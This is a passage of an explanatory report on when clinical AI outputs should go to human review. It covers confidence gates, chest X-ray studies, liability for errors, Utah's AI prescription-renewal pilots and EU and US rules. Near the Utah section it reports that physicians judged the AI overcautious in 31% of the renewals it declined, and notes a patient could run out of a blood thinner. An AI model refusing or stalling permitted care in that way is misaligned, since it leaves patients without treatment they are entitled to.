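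Reviewers can also save time by checking only part of a case. Tan and colleagues split the review of scientific papers into ten aspects. AI scores combined with human judgements on three aspects predicted a paper's overall score almost as well as human judgements on all ten. The most useful aspects to check were those that affected the overall score and where the AI's score left the human judgement uncertain. A large gap between the AI and human scores didn't by itself make an aspect worth checking, because software can correct an AI that is always too generous by the same amount.

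The value of a slot also changes with the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy when each deferred case makes later ones wait. The AI should defer only when the expected cost of its error exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra delay, so it should defer less as the queue grows. The model assumes that all errors have the same cost and that experts are always right, but L and q are easy to add. If the queue raises r from 20 to 100, the net benefit of reviewing B falls from 70 to −10, and the AI handles B alone. C still goes to a clinician until r reaches 1,000.

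In their model, the AI's answer is released without review whenever the review queue is full. A hospital shouldn't copy that for a case like C, because it can usually hold the result until a reviewer is free.

### When the gate is a temporary answer

So far, the p of 0.005 in case D has counted as a fact. Suppose the hospital has actually checked only 100 cases of this kind, with no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.03. Putting that figure into the net-benefit formula gives

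(0.03 − 0.01) × 100,000 − 20 = 1,980,

and D goes to a clinician.

With the same evidence and the same q and r, a clinician should review any case where 0.02 × L is more than 20, in other words where L is above 1,000. This is a hard gate, and it follows from the net-benefit rule without anyone having decided that criticality should override confidence. As error-free cases accumulate, the gate rises and then disappears:

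| Error-free cases | Upper bound on p | Clinician reviews if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 0.015 | 4,000 |
| 250 | 0.012 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 0.01 | No gate |

The cases have to resemble D and come from the same version of the software, and the hospital may need many more than 300. If the AI's true error rate is 1 in 200, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 cases is only about 22%. After one or two errors, the hospital has to keep counting cases. At that error rate, it would need roughly 2,000 cases for an 80% chance of showing that D can skip review.

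Evidence about reviewers could also justify lifting the gate. The calculation uses a pessimistic figure for the AI and an ordinary estimate for the clinician, which favours review. This is a reasonable start if review is the existing practice, but the hospital should measure q while the gate is in place. If q turned out to be 0.03, the 100 cases would already be enough to lift the gate.

A gate that sends cases to human review also produces the evidence needed to remove it. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system learns whether the AI was right only when an expert reviews the case. Their algorithm therefore starts by assuming that the AI is always wrong, and relaxes that assumption as correct answers come in. A system that used a simple average instead might do well on its first few cases, stop deferring to experts, and never get the reviews that would reveal its mistake.

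Lifting the gate ends this supply of checked cases, so the hospital has to keep checking a random sample and restore the gate if errors appear or the software changes. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose a similar progression for whole systems. A system would start by only raising alerts, then make recommendations that a person checks, and finally take a limited part in a few well-defined tasks. Each step up requires more evidence, and people still supervise the system at the last one.

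### Which rule is easiest to live with?

| Rule | How easy to explain | What an auditor has to check | Most dangerous wrong input | When reviewers are overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | Very easy | p | p on critical cases | Keeps the least confident cases, however trivial |
| Gate or low confidence | Easy | p, L | L close to the gate | Gives no order among flagged cases |
| Sliding threshold | Easy, as a short list of cut-offs | p, L | The highest cut-off | Somebody has to lower the cut-offs |
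| Product | Fairly easy | p, L | p and L equally | Ranks cases, but puts D above B |
| Net benefit | Harder | p, L, q, r | p and q | Drops the least useful reviews first |

Net benefit leads to the best choices when its inputs are right, but it requires more inputs, so there are more chances for error. If q is really 0.004 instead of 0.01, the figure for D changes from −520 to 80 and review becomes the better option. If q is really 0.02, the figure for C drops from 980 to −20. Mistakes in L matter less. C would still go to review even if its L were ten times too high, and D would stay with the AI at any L.

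The gate doesn't need q, so a hospital that has never measured q can still use it. Its weakness is the cut-off, which separates cases rated 49,000 and 51,000 even though no criticality score is accurate enough to tell them apart.

A gate is also harder to change quietly. Everybody in a laboratory would notice if cancers stopped going to a pathologist, but few would notice if somebody raised q from 0.010 to 0.015 to clear a backlog. An auditor would need a record of all four inputs for each case and the date of every change to q and r.

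A hospital can avoid some of this trouble by doing the net-benefit calculation once and publishing the result as a confidence threshold that rises with L. With q at 0.01 and r at 20, the AI needs a confidence of 0.97 to act alone at L = 1,000, 0.988 at 10,000 and 0.9898 at 100,000. Staff then have three cut-offs to follow, and the hospital can recalculate them when it has a better estimate of how often its reviewers are wrong.

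## What efficiency does clinician review give up?

Researchers have most closely studied the time autonomous AI could save on chest X-rays. Hospitals take huge numbers of them, many are normal, and software can identify some of the normal ones with high confidence. If the software reported those without human review, radiologists would not need to open them. A rule that sends them to a radiologist anyway gives up that time saving. The time lost depends on how long a normal X-ray takes to read and on which outputs count as critical.

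### Half of the normal X-rays, 15% of the work

In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024), Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a commercial program on 1,670 X-rays taken at two Dutch hospitals in October 2016. The program scores each of ten abnormalities from 0 to 100. It wasn't designed to recognise normal X-rays, so the team treated an X-ray as normal if its highest score was low. Three chest radiologists sorted the same X-rays by how much the findings mattered.

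| Radiologists' verdict | All X-rays | Called normal at a cautious cut-off | Called normal at the default cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 479 | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant finding | 332 | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant finding | 339 | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent finding | 501 | 4 | 28 |
| Critical finding | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,670 | 314 | 753 |

At the cautious cut-off, the program identified 53% of the normal X-rays as normal. It flagged 497 of the 501 urgent cases (99.2%) and all 19 critical ones, such as collapsed lungs. The 314 X-rays it cleared made up 15.1% of the radiologists' workload, which also included bedside and children's X-rays that the study left out. This share is much lower than 53% mainly because fewer than three in ten X-rays were normal.

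Only one of the four urgent misses was clearly serious, a mass at the root of the lung that a CT scan confirmed. Another was a lymph node that earlier scans had shown to be stable. The perfect score on critical findings, 19 out of 19, is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%.

The default cut-off would remove 36% of the workload, but the extra X-rays it clears are much riskier. It clears 439 more than the cautious cut-off, and 24 of those, or about one in 18, have urgent findings. Among the 314 X-rays that the cautious cut-off clears, the rate is one in 79.

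### Do other studies agree?

Most estimates in the table below are similar in size. The earliest, by Dyer and colleagues, comes from a review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026). The others come from *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* by Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* by Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), and *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* by Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026).

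| Study | X-rays | Share AI could report alone | Missed findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyer and colleagues, UK | 3,887 | 15% | 13 of any kind |
| Plesner and colleagues, Denmark | 1,529 | 8% | 10, one of them critical |
| Smith and colleagues, England | 4,654 | 20% | 36, none clinically significant |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, Netherlands | 2,080 | 15% | 60, four of them urgent |
| Storey and colleagues, UK | 63,083 | 20% | 31 clinically significant |

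In two of these studies, the AI also missed far less than radiologists did, but it had few chances to miss anything because it flagged most X-rays as possibly abnormal. In Dyer's, the AI missed 0.33% and radiologists missed 13.5%. In Plesner's, the AI flagged 99.8% of critical X-rays, while radiologists' reports picked up 93.5%. Dyer's program flagged 85% of all X-rays and Plesner's flagged 91%, and a radiologist who flagged that many would rarely miss anything either.

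Smith and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the software, studied it in live use on X-rays that family doctors had requested. About half of the 36 errors involved old bone changes or poor-quality images. Yet independent radiologists still checked every X-ray that the software had confidently called normal, nearly always within a day, so the reading had moved to other radiologists rather than disappeared.

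Storey and colleagues report the largest prospective result from Britain. Their software ran for a year at five NHS sites without influencing anyone's care, so the trial couldn't measure time saved. Experts reviewed only the cases where the software disagreed with the radiologist's report, so the 31 misses don't include anything that both the software and the radiologist overlooked.

Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies, only two of them prospective, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low, but still concluded that autonomous sorting is ready for clinical practice. Their average of 42% of X-rays sorted by AI is too inconsistent to use for planning, partly because it mixes percentages of normal X-rays with percentages of all X-rays. In one of the studies, from India, the AI cleared 99.8% of a million X-rays, but hardly any of the million were abnormal, and the AI missed a third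 of those that were.

The review's most impressive result comes from Moscow, where AI sorted 55% of about 576,000 screening X-rays and costs fell by 44% over five months. Several of the reviewers ran that study. The review also lists no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe unless the study treated every X-ray the AI called abnormal as truly abnormal.

### Are the AI's misses worse than radiologists' misses?

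An AI's misses can be more serious than radiologists' misses, even when both miss the same number of cases. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner's group adjusted a commercial program until it missed as many abnormal X-rays as the original radiology reports had, 158 out of 1,231. A radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether the AI or a radiologist had made it. Of the AI's misses, 27 were critical and 80 were harmless, compared with 14 and 100 of the radiologists'.

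Plesner's explanation, in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), is that radiologists interpret an X-ray in light of the patient's situation and the AI doesn't. A radiologist who knows that a patient has lost weight will look harder for a tumour.

Comparing p with q is therefore not enough here, because the average harm of an error, L, is higher for the AI. To match the radiologists on critical misses, the program had to catch 95.4% of abnormal X-rays, compared with the radiologists' 87.2%. This requires a stricter cut-off, but the program can still usefully reduce the radiologists' workload. Even when set to catch 98% of abnormal X-rays, it could clear just over half of the unremarkable ones, or about a fifth of all X-rays.

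### What does it cost to catch one miss?

Storey's figures give a rough estimate of the radiologist time that review would take. The AI called 12,422 X-rays normal, and the radiologist had reported a clinically significant finding in 31 of them. If a hospital had radiologists read every X-ray the AI confidently called normal, they would do about 400 readings per significant finding. At an assumed minute per reading, that is a little under seven hours.

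Clinician review may add less than the 31 findings suggest. Some would probably have come to light anyway, and a radiologist who sees the AI's "normal" first may overlook more of them because of automation bias. Spending seven hours to find an early lung cancer still seems worthwhile, but that time could also go to X-rays that the AI has flagged, where abnormalities are much more common.

### Why fewer cases save less time

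Normal cases are usually the quickest to read. Jia and colleagues make this point against their own proposal and warn that it is misleading to report a fall in cases as an equal fall in workload.

To illustrate the size of the gap, suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 biopsies a year, of which 3,500 are normal, and the AI reports 1,680 of the normal ones without a pathologist's review. A pathologist spends two minutes on a normal biopsy and six on an abnormal one.

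- Reading everything takes 3,500 × 2 + 6,500 × 6 = 46,000 minutes.
- The AI saves 1,680 × 2 = 3,360 minutes, or 56 hours.
- Cases fall by 16.8%, but reading time falls by only 7.3%.

The share of time saved is the share of cases removed, multiplied by the time a removed case takes and divided by the average time per case. Here that is 16.8% × 2 ÷ 4.6.

Real reading times show a smaller gap. In the German breast-screening study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The examinations tagged as normal were 56.7% of the total but, on these figures, took about 43% of the reading time. The tag may have made radiologists read faster, so that share might have been higher without it.

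Savings also vary between hospitals. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* modelled letting AI handle only the prostate scans it was most certain about. This would have cut radiologists' workload by 20% at one centre, 10% at another and 0% at the third.

### Breast screening: fewer readings, but still a reader

Breast screening offers a larger saving because European programmes normally use two readers. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, AI scored each mammogram in one group. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. This cut the number of readings by 44% and found more cancers than double reading without AI. Follow-up results published in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

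A human read every case in MASAI, so the AI never acted alone. A programme that moves from two readers per case to at least one can save at most half of its readings, and the trial achieved most of that saving. A hospital where one pathologist reads each biopsy can't save readings this way because it has no second reader to remove.

The German study, which wasn't randomised, simulated having no radiologist read the examinations tagged as normal. The AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate 15% lower. Vara's newly certified product allows this in practice. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that the company sets the cut-off for each site and tracks changes in equipment and daily performance. That monitoring takes resources, which reduces the saving.

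### The harm of reviewing too much

In Britain, an estimated 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They put the shortage of radiologists at 30% and expect it to reach 40% by 2028. Some of the waiting patients have cancer, and they wait longer when radiologists spend time reviewing X-rays that the AI has confidently called normal.

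Even a 7% saving can matter a great deal to a department that is slightly short of staff. If the invented laboratory needs 767 hours of reading a year but has staff for only 740, its backlog grows by about 350 cases a year. With the AI handling 1,680 normal biopsies, the laboratory needs only 711 hours, and the backlog shrinks at about the same rate.

Hospitals can reduce the most dangerous delays by using AI to reorder the queue while radiologists still report every X-ray. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* describes a simulation in which AI moved suspicious X-rays forward. The average wait fell from 11.2 to 2.7 days for critical X-rays but rose from 7.5 to 13 days for normal ones. Any serious case that the AI wrongly called normal would also have waited longer, though a radiologist would eventually have seen it. Reordering the queue is probably the best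 way for a hospital that insists on human review to limit the harm from delays.

Reviewing too much may also make the review worse. If one in 400 of the AI's confident all-clears is seriously wrong, as in Storey's trial, a pathologist who checks all 1,680 in the invented laboratory will encounter about four serious errors a year. With errors this rare, the pathologist could start signing off out of habit, and the laboratory would spend 56 hours a year on a check that catches very little.

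Reading fewer cases should tire pathologists less, but Nash and colleagues point out that the remaining cases are harder. In the hypothetical laboratory, the share of abnormal biopsies in pathologists' caseload rises from 65% to 78%. Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks or keeping some normal cases in the list, but they don't measure fatigue under either arrangement.

### The harm of reviewing too little

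Trainees learn what disease looks like partly by seeing hundreds of cases without it. Jia and colleagues worry that autonomous AI would leave them too few simple cases to learn from. Nash and colleagues add that recognising a normal X-ray with confidence is sometimes harder than spotting disease, and that experienced radiologists also need regular practice at it.

Jia and colleagues fear that a pathologist who mostly sees abnormal slides may also come to expect disease, and so find it where there is none. But Vasilev and colleagues note that radiologists who look at normal screening X-rays all day may already miss the occasional abnormal one. Removing normal cases could therefore increase both correct diagnoses and false alarms, and these papers don't measure which effect is larger.

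More direct evidence on the loss of skill comes from a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the fall.

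These doctors had worked alongside AI, as a clinician does in the clinician-and-AI pathway that Jia and colleagues recommend for critical decisions, and hadn't handed any cases over to it. If the fall was a real loss of skill, sending more cases to clinicians doesn't necessarily protect their skills. Protecting them may depend more on whether clinicians make their own judgement before they see the AI's.

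One remedy that takes fairly little time is to return some of the cases the AI has cleared to the ordinary queue. Nash and colleagues suggest using random samples to audit the AI and, separately, to keep radiologists used to normal cases. The same sample could serve both purposes if reviewers weren't told which cases the AI had cleared. Returning a tenth of the cleared cases would take the invented laboratory 5.6 hours a year and reduce its saving from 7.3% to 6.6%.

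### How much of the saving survives a gate?

How much efficiency clinician review gives up depends on which outputs count as critical. Suppose the invented laboratory's AI is also confident about 3,120 of the abnormal biopsies, the same proportion as for normal ones (48%), and that a third of those are urgent. If the laboratory let the AI report every biopsy it was confident about, the AI would handle 4,800 biopsies and save 368 hours a year. The table shows how much of this would remain under different gates.

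| Outputs that always go to a pathologist | Biopsies reported by AI alone | Hours saved | Share of the 368 hours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 | 368 | 100% |
| Urgent abnormal | 3,760 | 264 | 72% |
| All abnormal | 1,680 | 56 | 15% |
| All abnormal, plus the most critical quarter of all-clears | 1,260 | 42 | 11% |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Jia and colleagues' rule for COBIx corresponds to the third row. Almost all of the loss comes from reviewing abnormal outputs, which are slow to read. Reviewing the riskiest all-clears as well adds only 14 hours, so a laboratory that already reviews every abnormal output can be quite cautious about the all-clears it releases without losing much more time. The 368-hour figure is probably too high, because the abnormal biopsies an AI is confident about may be the easier ones, which take a pathologist less than six minutes.

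CoDoC, which also let AI decide some positive cases, removed about two-thirds of readings in simulation. AI may be closer to handling abnormal cases than the chest X-ray studies suggest. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which readers noted missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports.

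AI can also save time on cases that a clinician still reviews. In the invented laboratory, reporting abnormal biopsies 9% faster would save slightly more time than never opening the 1,680 normal ones. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes a 2025 study in which AI-drafted X-ray reports made documentation 15.5% more efficient with no loss of accuracy. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues, which also found that AI made chest X-ray reading faster, though no more accurate.

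Such gains aren't guaranteed. *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals* describes a survey in which 17 of 34 respondents said AI hadn't changed their workload, and only 11 said it had fallen. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which findings are real. A hospital should time its own clinicians with and without the tool before counting on faster review to offset the time a gate adds.

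## Who is answerable, and what do the rules require?

A hospital might want a clinician involved in a critical decision even if review prevented no errors. Somebody has to answer for the decision, explain it to the patient and take account of what the patient wants. These benefits belong in v, the term for the value of review in itself in the expected-harm calculation. The size of v depends on what the clinician can actually do.

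### Answering, explaining and listening

Answering for a decision means telling the patient what went wrong, putting it right where possible, and facing discipline or a claim for damages if somebody was careless. A hospital owes all of this to a patient whose cancer its AI missed. But the party that answers need not have reviewed the case. Laboratories release routine blood results that nobody has checked individually, and they still answer for mistakes. Every decision needs a named party to answer for it, which could be the hospital or the software company, but this does not require a clinician to review every case.

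Explaining a result requires more of the clinician. A pathologist who examined the slide can say why it looked normal, but one who only signed the AI's report can only repeat the AI's reasons, if it gave any, or make up others that had nothing to do with the result. A log of the AI's reasoning could be more useful to the patient than the second pathologist's explanation, provided the logged reasons actually produced the output.

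The argument from patients' values is strongest for treatment decisions. Whether a frail 85-year-old has surgery for cancer depends on the patient's wishes, so a clinician needs to be part of that conversation. Whether the biopsy contains cancer doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, so the AI's reading of the slide could still stand without review. How much a decision depends on the patient's values is also only loosely related to how critical it is. A poor choice of acne cream does little harm, yet only the patient can say whether faster results are worth sore skin.

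Patients seem to value a doctor's involvement for its own sake. In a 2025 survey by Busch and colleagues, cited by LaRocco and colleagues, almost three-quarters of nearly 14,000 hospital patients in 43 countries preferred decisions led by a physician, even if that made the decisions slightly less accurate. A patient might answer differently if "slightly" meant twice the chance of a missed cancer, as it does for some critical decisions under a hard gate.

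### When the clinician becomes a liability sink

A liability sink is a person who takes the blame for a system's errors without having had a real chance to prevent them. Suppose a physician has one minute to review each AI-written prescription renewal, and one of the renewed drugs interacts dangerously with another that is missing from the patient's record. The physician sees the same incomplete record as the AI and approves the renewal. The physician is now formally responsible, but the review did not make the patient any safer. It may also make later patients less safe, because the developer has less reason to fix a fault if the physician's insurer pays for the harm it causes.

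The outputs that an override would send to clinicians are the ones most likely to turn those clinicians into liability sinks. An error would do great harm, but the AI is nearly always right and its few errors are hard to spot. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a clinician in that position may well agree with a wrong answer.

This is a good objection to nominal review, but it is much weaker when the clinician has time to examine the case, some evidence the AI lacks, and the authority to overrule it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, argue that human control belongs where intervention can affect the outcome. A hospital could apply the same test before making anyone responsible for a decision. If reviewers catch hardly any of the errors it deliberately adds to their queue, the hospital should answer for the AI's confident errors and leave clinicians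 to answer for the judgements they actually make.

Clinicians may have little help when an AI output looks doubtful. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Accountability rested largely with institutions, but the clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

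### What 136 prescribers would accept

LaRocco and colleagues' June 2026 survey is the most direct evidence on what clinicians would accept. Three-quarters of the 136 respondents were physicians, 86% already used AI at work, and most came from a single university-associated hospital system.

Support for letting AI prescribe without a clinician's sign-off was low, and it depended only partly on criticality. It was 23.5% for the simplest low-risk refills, but about 5% or less for both high-risk refills and new prescriptions of low-risk drugs. With a refill, someone has already examined the patient and decided the drug is suitable.

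Most respondents also wanted a safeguard based on the AI's confidence. The survey described a mechanism that stops the AI and calls a clinician when its calibrated confidence falls below a threshold, and 67.4% chose the answer "I would not permit AI agents to prescribe drugs without it". This shouldn't be read as support for autonomous prescribing with the safeguard in place, because the question offered no answer for people who would never permit AI prescribing. Given how low support was elsewhere, many of the 67.4% may be among them.

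Respondents also rated the safety of two AI agents against one that never escalates, on a scale where 3 meant equally safe. The agent with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71, and the one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06. Respondents apparently thought a safeguard triggered by unreliable scores was worse than none, perhaps because people would trust it.

Together, these clinicians ask for limits based on both criticality and confidence. They want high-risk prescriptions to go to a clinician, along with low-risk refills when the AI is unsure. But nobody asked them whether a high-risk refill would be acceptable at 99.9% confidence, so their answers don't show whether they want human review of every high-risk decision or a confidence threshold that rises steeply with risk.

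No single party had majority support to set the confidence threshold. Regulators, independent clinical boards and mixed bodies that include patients together had 59.5% support. Only 5.3% chose the AI company, which has the most to gain from a low threshold.

Clinicians wanted to see different things depending on why the AI's confidence was low. When several drugs were defensible, 71.0% wanted a summary of the options and 15.3% the patient's data with no AI recommendation. When the AI had seen few similar patients, 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% the data alone. Preferring the data alone makes sense in that case as a defence against automation bias, because the AI's suggestion is worth little.

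LaRocco and colleagues then asked respondents to rate each party's responsibility for a serious drug reaction from 0 to 5. In two scenarios, the AI prescribed without telling the clinician anything. In the other two, it reported its confidence and escalated, and the clinician agreed. In all four, respondents held the AI company, the regulator and the health system more responsible, on average, than the clinician and patient. But respondents always rated the patient lowest, even though the patient had consented to the AI, so grouping the clinician with the patient understates the clinician's share.

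When the AI acted alone, prescribers assigned the company 0.29 points more responsibility if the AI had been confident than if it had been unsure. When the clinician had agreed with the AI, they assigned the clinician 0.16 points less if the AI had been confident. They seem to regard a confident error as mainly the developer's fault, which fits poorly with a gate that makes a clinician answer for those errors.

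LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more liability when they can see the AI's confidence and reasoning. Their survey only weakly supports this, because the clinician in the escalated scenarios also approved the prescription, which is reason enough to hold them responsible. The survey also didn't compare a clinician who saw the AI's reasoning with one who didn't. In the written comments, the most common worry was that clinicians would take the blame by default. One respondent wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

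### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing many of these questions on real patients. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of existing prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks pharmacy records for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

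The agreement lists 192 drugs. It excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and any change to treatment, and the company also left out injectable drugs. The list has no warfarin, lithium or methotrexate, which all need regular blood tests. So criticality influenced what the AI may renew, but the list still ranges from vitamin E and allergy tablets to apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that prevent strokes and can cause fatal bleeding. The state has since removed one drug, according to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board.

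Within the list, the AI calls a physician when a case is too complex, when information conflicts or when the patient may have complications. Patients and pharmacists can also request a physician. The agreement doesn't mention a confidence score, so its written conditions don't include the safeguard that most of LaRocco's respondents demanded.

Utah's newer pilot with Nolla Health, which covers first prescriptions for acne, has similar stages (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

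| Stage | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients: a physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy gets it | 100 patients: a physician approves each prescription first |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients: a physician reviews every decision afterwards | 500 patients: a physician reviews them afterwards, every day |
| 3 | A physician reviews 5–10% each month | A physician reviews a sample each week |

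These stages are a temporary gate, like the one the net-benefit rule produces when nobody knows the AI's error rate, but Doctronic's gate is short. By the rule of three, if 250 patients had no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If each patient renewed one drug, there would be an average of little more than one patient per drug on the list, so the first stage could end with almost no evidence about blood thinners. A better design would count patients separately for the riskiest drugs and keep the gate in place longer for those drugs.

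Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician thought it was. Since the second physician saw just the disagreements, this procedure could only raise the AI's score.

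The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new drug, the physicians would probably agree with it and be wrong too. Utah has started an independent evaluation.

Physicians thought the AI was overcautious in 31% of the cases they reviewed after it declined to renew a prescription. In its slides, the state calls overcaution good. It is good when the patient no longer needs the drug, but a patient who runs out of a blood thinner while waiting for a physician could have a stroke.

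The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months in, reports that there were no serious safety incidents and that the disagreements were rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to trick the system found some weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Later stages will record how satisfied patients are and how often they ask for a physician, which will show what patients do when a human is available.

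In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state replied that a physician was reviewing every refill (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. But the existing standard may be lower than the critics assume, because ordinary renewals often get limited individual review (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

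The agreement deals with one kind of liability sink. Utah won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. Harmed patients keep their legal remedies, including against Doctronic. They could presumably still sue the named clinician, so the clinician's protection is partial. The state's slides mention later changes to the terms to clarify liability.

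Federal law is less settled. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. But Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can waive only its own requirements, and asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed FDA review. Nolla's pilot also covers new prescriptions of low-risk drugs, a use that hardly any of LaRocco's respondents supported. It limits criticality by excluding severe acne and drugs taken by mouth, and according to Mesko's *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (2026), it refers uncertain cases to physicians. In that respect it is closer than Doctronic's pilot to what the respondents asked for.

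### Where delegation begins

Liu and Liu's scale of clinical autonomy, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) in November 2026, helps show what changes between these stages. The prescribing examples below are illustrations and don't come from their paper.

| Level | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supply information | Show the patient's latest kidney tests |
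| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend | Suggest renewing the drug |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an order that a person must authorise | Doctronic's first 250 patients |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within limits, with nobody authorising the case | Doctronic's later stages |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care and adapt as it goes | Adjust a dose over several months |

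Liu and Liu place the line between A2 and A3, where a system starts to act without authorisation for the specific case. At A2, each case still needs authorisation, which must be explicit and informed. Doctronic would cross the line at its 251st patient. In the second stage, physicians would still review every decision, but only after the pharmacy had the prescription. Later review can improve the system and may come in time to stop the drug, but it doesn't authorise the prescription.

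Whether authorisation is informed matters as much as when it is given. A physician who approves 60 renewals an hour without opening the records gives explicit authorisation, but it is doubtful that this authorisation is informed. A hospital could then report that its software operates at A2 when in practice it operates at A3, with the physician there to bear the liability.

The level depends on who authorises the action. Actions at A3 can carry any degree of risk, and the software's confidence in them can be high or low, so the scale doesn't determine when A3 is acceptable. To decide that, Liu and Liu propose a written case linking the software's authority to evidence from the place where it will be used, and rules for suspending or downgrading that authority when conditions change. They accept that some tasks may be better left at A1 or A2.

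Their paper on embodied AI, which covers machines that physically act on patients, comes much closer to a criticality override. A machine must be competent, but what it may do also depends on whether staff could detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat its effects, and limit the damage. In their example, a machine that repositions patients is restricted, redesigned or refused permission if it fails these tests, however well it performs. This is easier to defend than a gate on biopsy reports, because a person standing beside the machine may be able to stop it halfway. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested it yet.

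### What the main rules turn on

None of the four main rules and proposals requires human review because a particular output is critical, and none sets a confidence threshold.

| Rule | Status | Main test | Turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, not yet in force for medical devices | Can people oversee the system effectively, given its risks? | Criticality, for the system as a whole |
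| FDA decision-support guidance | In use since January 2026 | Can a clinician independently review the basis for the advice? | Neither |
| H.R. 238 | Bill in the US Congress | Have the state and the FDA both authorised the AI? | Neither |
| American Medical Association framework | Professional guidance, October 2026 | Has the AI earned its authority through evidence? | Neither |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. The oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must give these people the necessary training, authority and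 support, which is a fair answer to the liability-sink objection.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve each output. The drafters did write such a rule for remote biometric identification, where Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they wrote no equivalent for a cancer diagnosis. A hospital could therefore probably meet Article 14 with an AI-only pathway for some outputs, if staff monitored it properly and could switch it off. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2, 2028 at the latest.

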